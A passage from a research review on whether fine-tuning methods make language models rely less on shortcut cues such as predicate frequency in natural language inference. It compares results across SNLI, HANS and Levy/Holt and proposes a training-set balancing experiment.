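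| Test | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 76.7 → 86.4 | 81.2 → 88.3 | 85.0 → 90.2 |
| Counterfactual SNLI | 67.1 → 77.5 | 73.0 → 78.1 | 77.4 → 81.3 |
| HANS, reordered words | 88.8 → 94.6 | 89.3 → 95.4 | 91.0 → 98.2 |
| HANS, unbroken stretch | 73.4 → 72.0 | 78.3 → 76.5 | 76.0 → 77.8 |
| HANS, complete clause | 83.0 → 80.6 | 93.0 → 92.7 | 96.0 → 92.4 |

All three models improved on SNLI without getting worse on its counterfactual version. If they had only learned patterns specific to SNLI, their counterfactual scores might have dropped. But all three also got slightly worse on the HANS items where the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, so the benefit didn't extend to every form of word overlap.

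The improvement may come from the training data rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained on ANLI's hardest round and kept only the items that an untuned Qwen model had got wrong, which removed many items that a simple cue could solve. They didn't train the same models on the same items with ordinary labels, which would have separated the effect of the method from that of the data.

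*Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (Somayajula, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. Reinforcement learning scored higher on MNLI (88.8 to 87.0), RTE (84.3 to 80.4) and a diagnostic NLI test (52.7 to 45.1). The models gave labels without writing out any reasoning first, so written reasoning can't explain the difference. But the supervised models may have been poorly trained. On a simple sentiment task, supervised training scored 73.8, while the same model with a few examples in its prompt scored 84.2. The paper also doesn't split the NLI items by any cue, such as word frequency.

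There is no strong reason to expect that rewarding the correct label would remove a cue that predicts it. A model that followed word frequency in the 70% corpus would earn the reward 70% of the time. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on mathematical problems, cites evidence that this kind of training can reduce reliance on accidental patterns, but warns that rewarding correct answers may reinforce such patterns along with useful reasoning.

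Supervised training on written explanations has had mixed results. Miralles-González and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which models learned to give a label and then explain it, which reportedly made them rely less on accidental cues. When the team tried to replicate the study, they got much lower scores. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) found that most ways of adding explanations did worse than training on labels alone. The smallest model averaged 73.4 with labels only, 61.3 when it learned to reason before answering and 68.1 when it explained afterwards. It beat its labels-only score, averaging 77.0, only when the researchers calculated separate losses for labels and explanations, so that the longer explanations didn't outweigh the labels. The data were in Chinese, and none of the five evaluation tasks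 was NLI.

### Balancing predicate frequency itself

Neither these studies nor Cheng and colleagues balanced the frequency of predicates in NLI training data. The experiment would be fairly simple, and the entailment-graph data is the best place to start because it has the strongest frequency cue and its items resemble those in Levy/Holt.

Researchers would pick out the directional rules, check them by hand and use the converse of each rule as its negative example. If this left them with 1,000 sound consistent rules and 1,000 sound adversarial ones, they could then make three training sets, each with 1,250 rules plus their converses.

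| Training set | Consistent rules | Adversarial rules | Cue is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 1,000 | 250 | 80% |
| Balanced | 625 | 625 | 50% |
| Reversed | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |

The sets should match in the size of the frequency differences and in the mix of generalisations and consequences. The researchers would train the same model on each set several times and test it on verbs that don't appear in any of them. They should also test it after each pass through the data, because over the twelve passes that Cheng and colleagues used, a model could memorise the training items, and the loss would then no longer penalise its reliance on word frequency.

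The ordinary Levy/Holt score would be a misleading measure of success. Most of its items are consistent, so a model that stopped using frequency would probably lose points even if its inference hadn't changed. The average of the consistent and adversarial scores is fairer. For LLaMA-3-8B, training on the original entailment-graph data raised this average from 67.9 to 73.9, but also widened the gap between the two scores from 12 points to 23.

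Suppose the skewed set reproduced that result. If the balanced set also raised the average to about 74 but left the gap at 12 points or less, the corpus would be the cause of the extra frequency reliance, and the gain in inference would be real. If the average stayed near 68, the original gain probably depended on the cue. If the gap still grew to around 20 points, fine-tuning itself would be the more likely cause, perhaps because it strengthens whatever tendencies a model already has. The reversed set would help test this, because a model that learns the cue from its data should favour rarer hypotheses after training on that set.

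A smaller gap after balanced training could mean that the model stopped relying on frequency, or that it learned more about entailments from common verbs to rarer ones, since the balanced set contains more of them. A fourth version could help separate these explanations by using the skewed set but counting each adversarial item four times in the loss, which removes the cue without adding new rules. If the gap shrank about as much as with the balanced set, removing the cue was probably the reason.

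These experiments should take little compute. The training sets would be less than a quarter of the size of the original entailment-graph data, and the first runs would need only an 8-billion-parameter model. A Levy/Holt test took Cheng and colleagues about half an hour.
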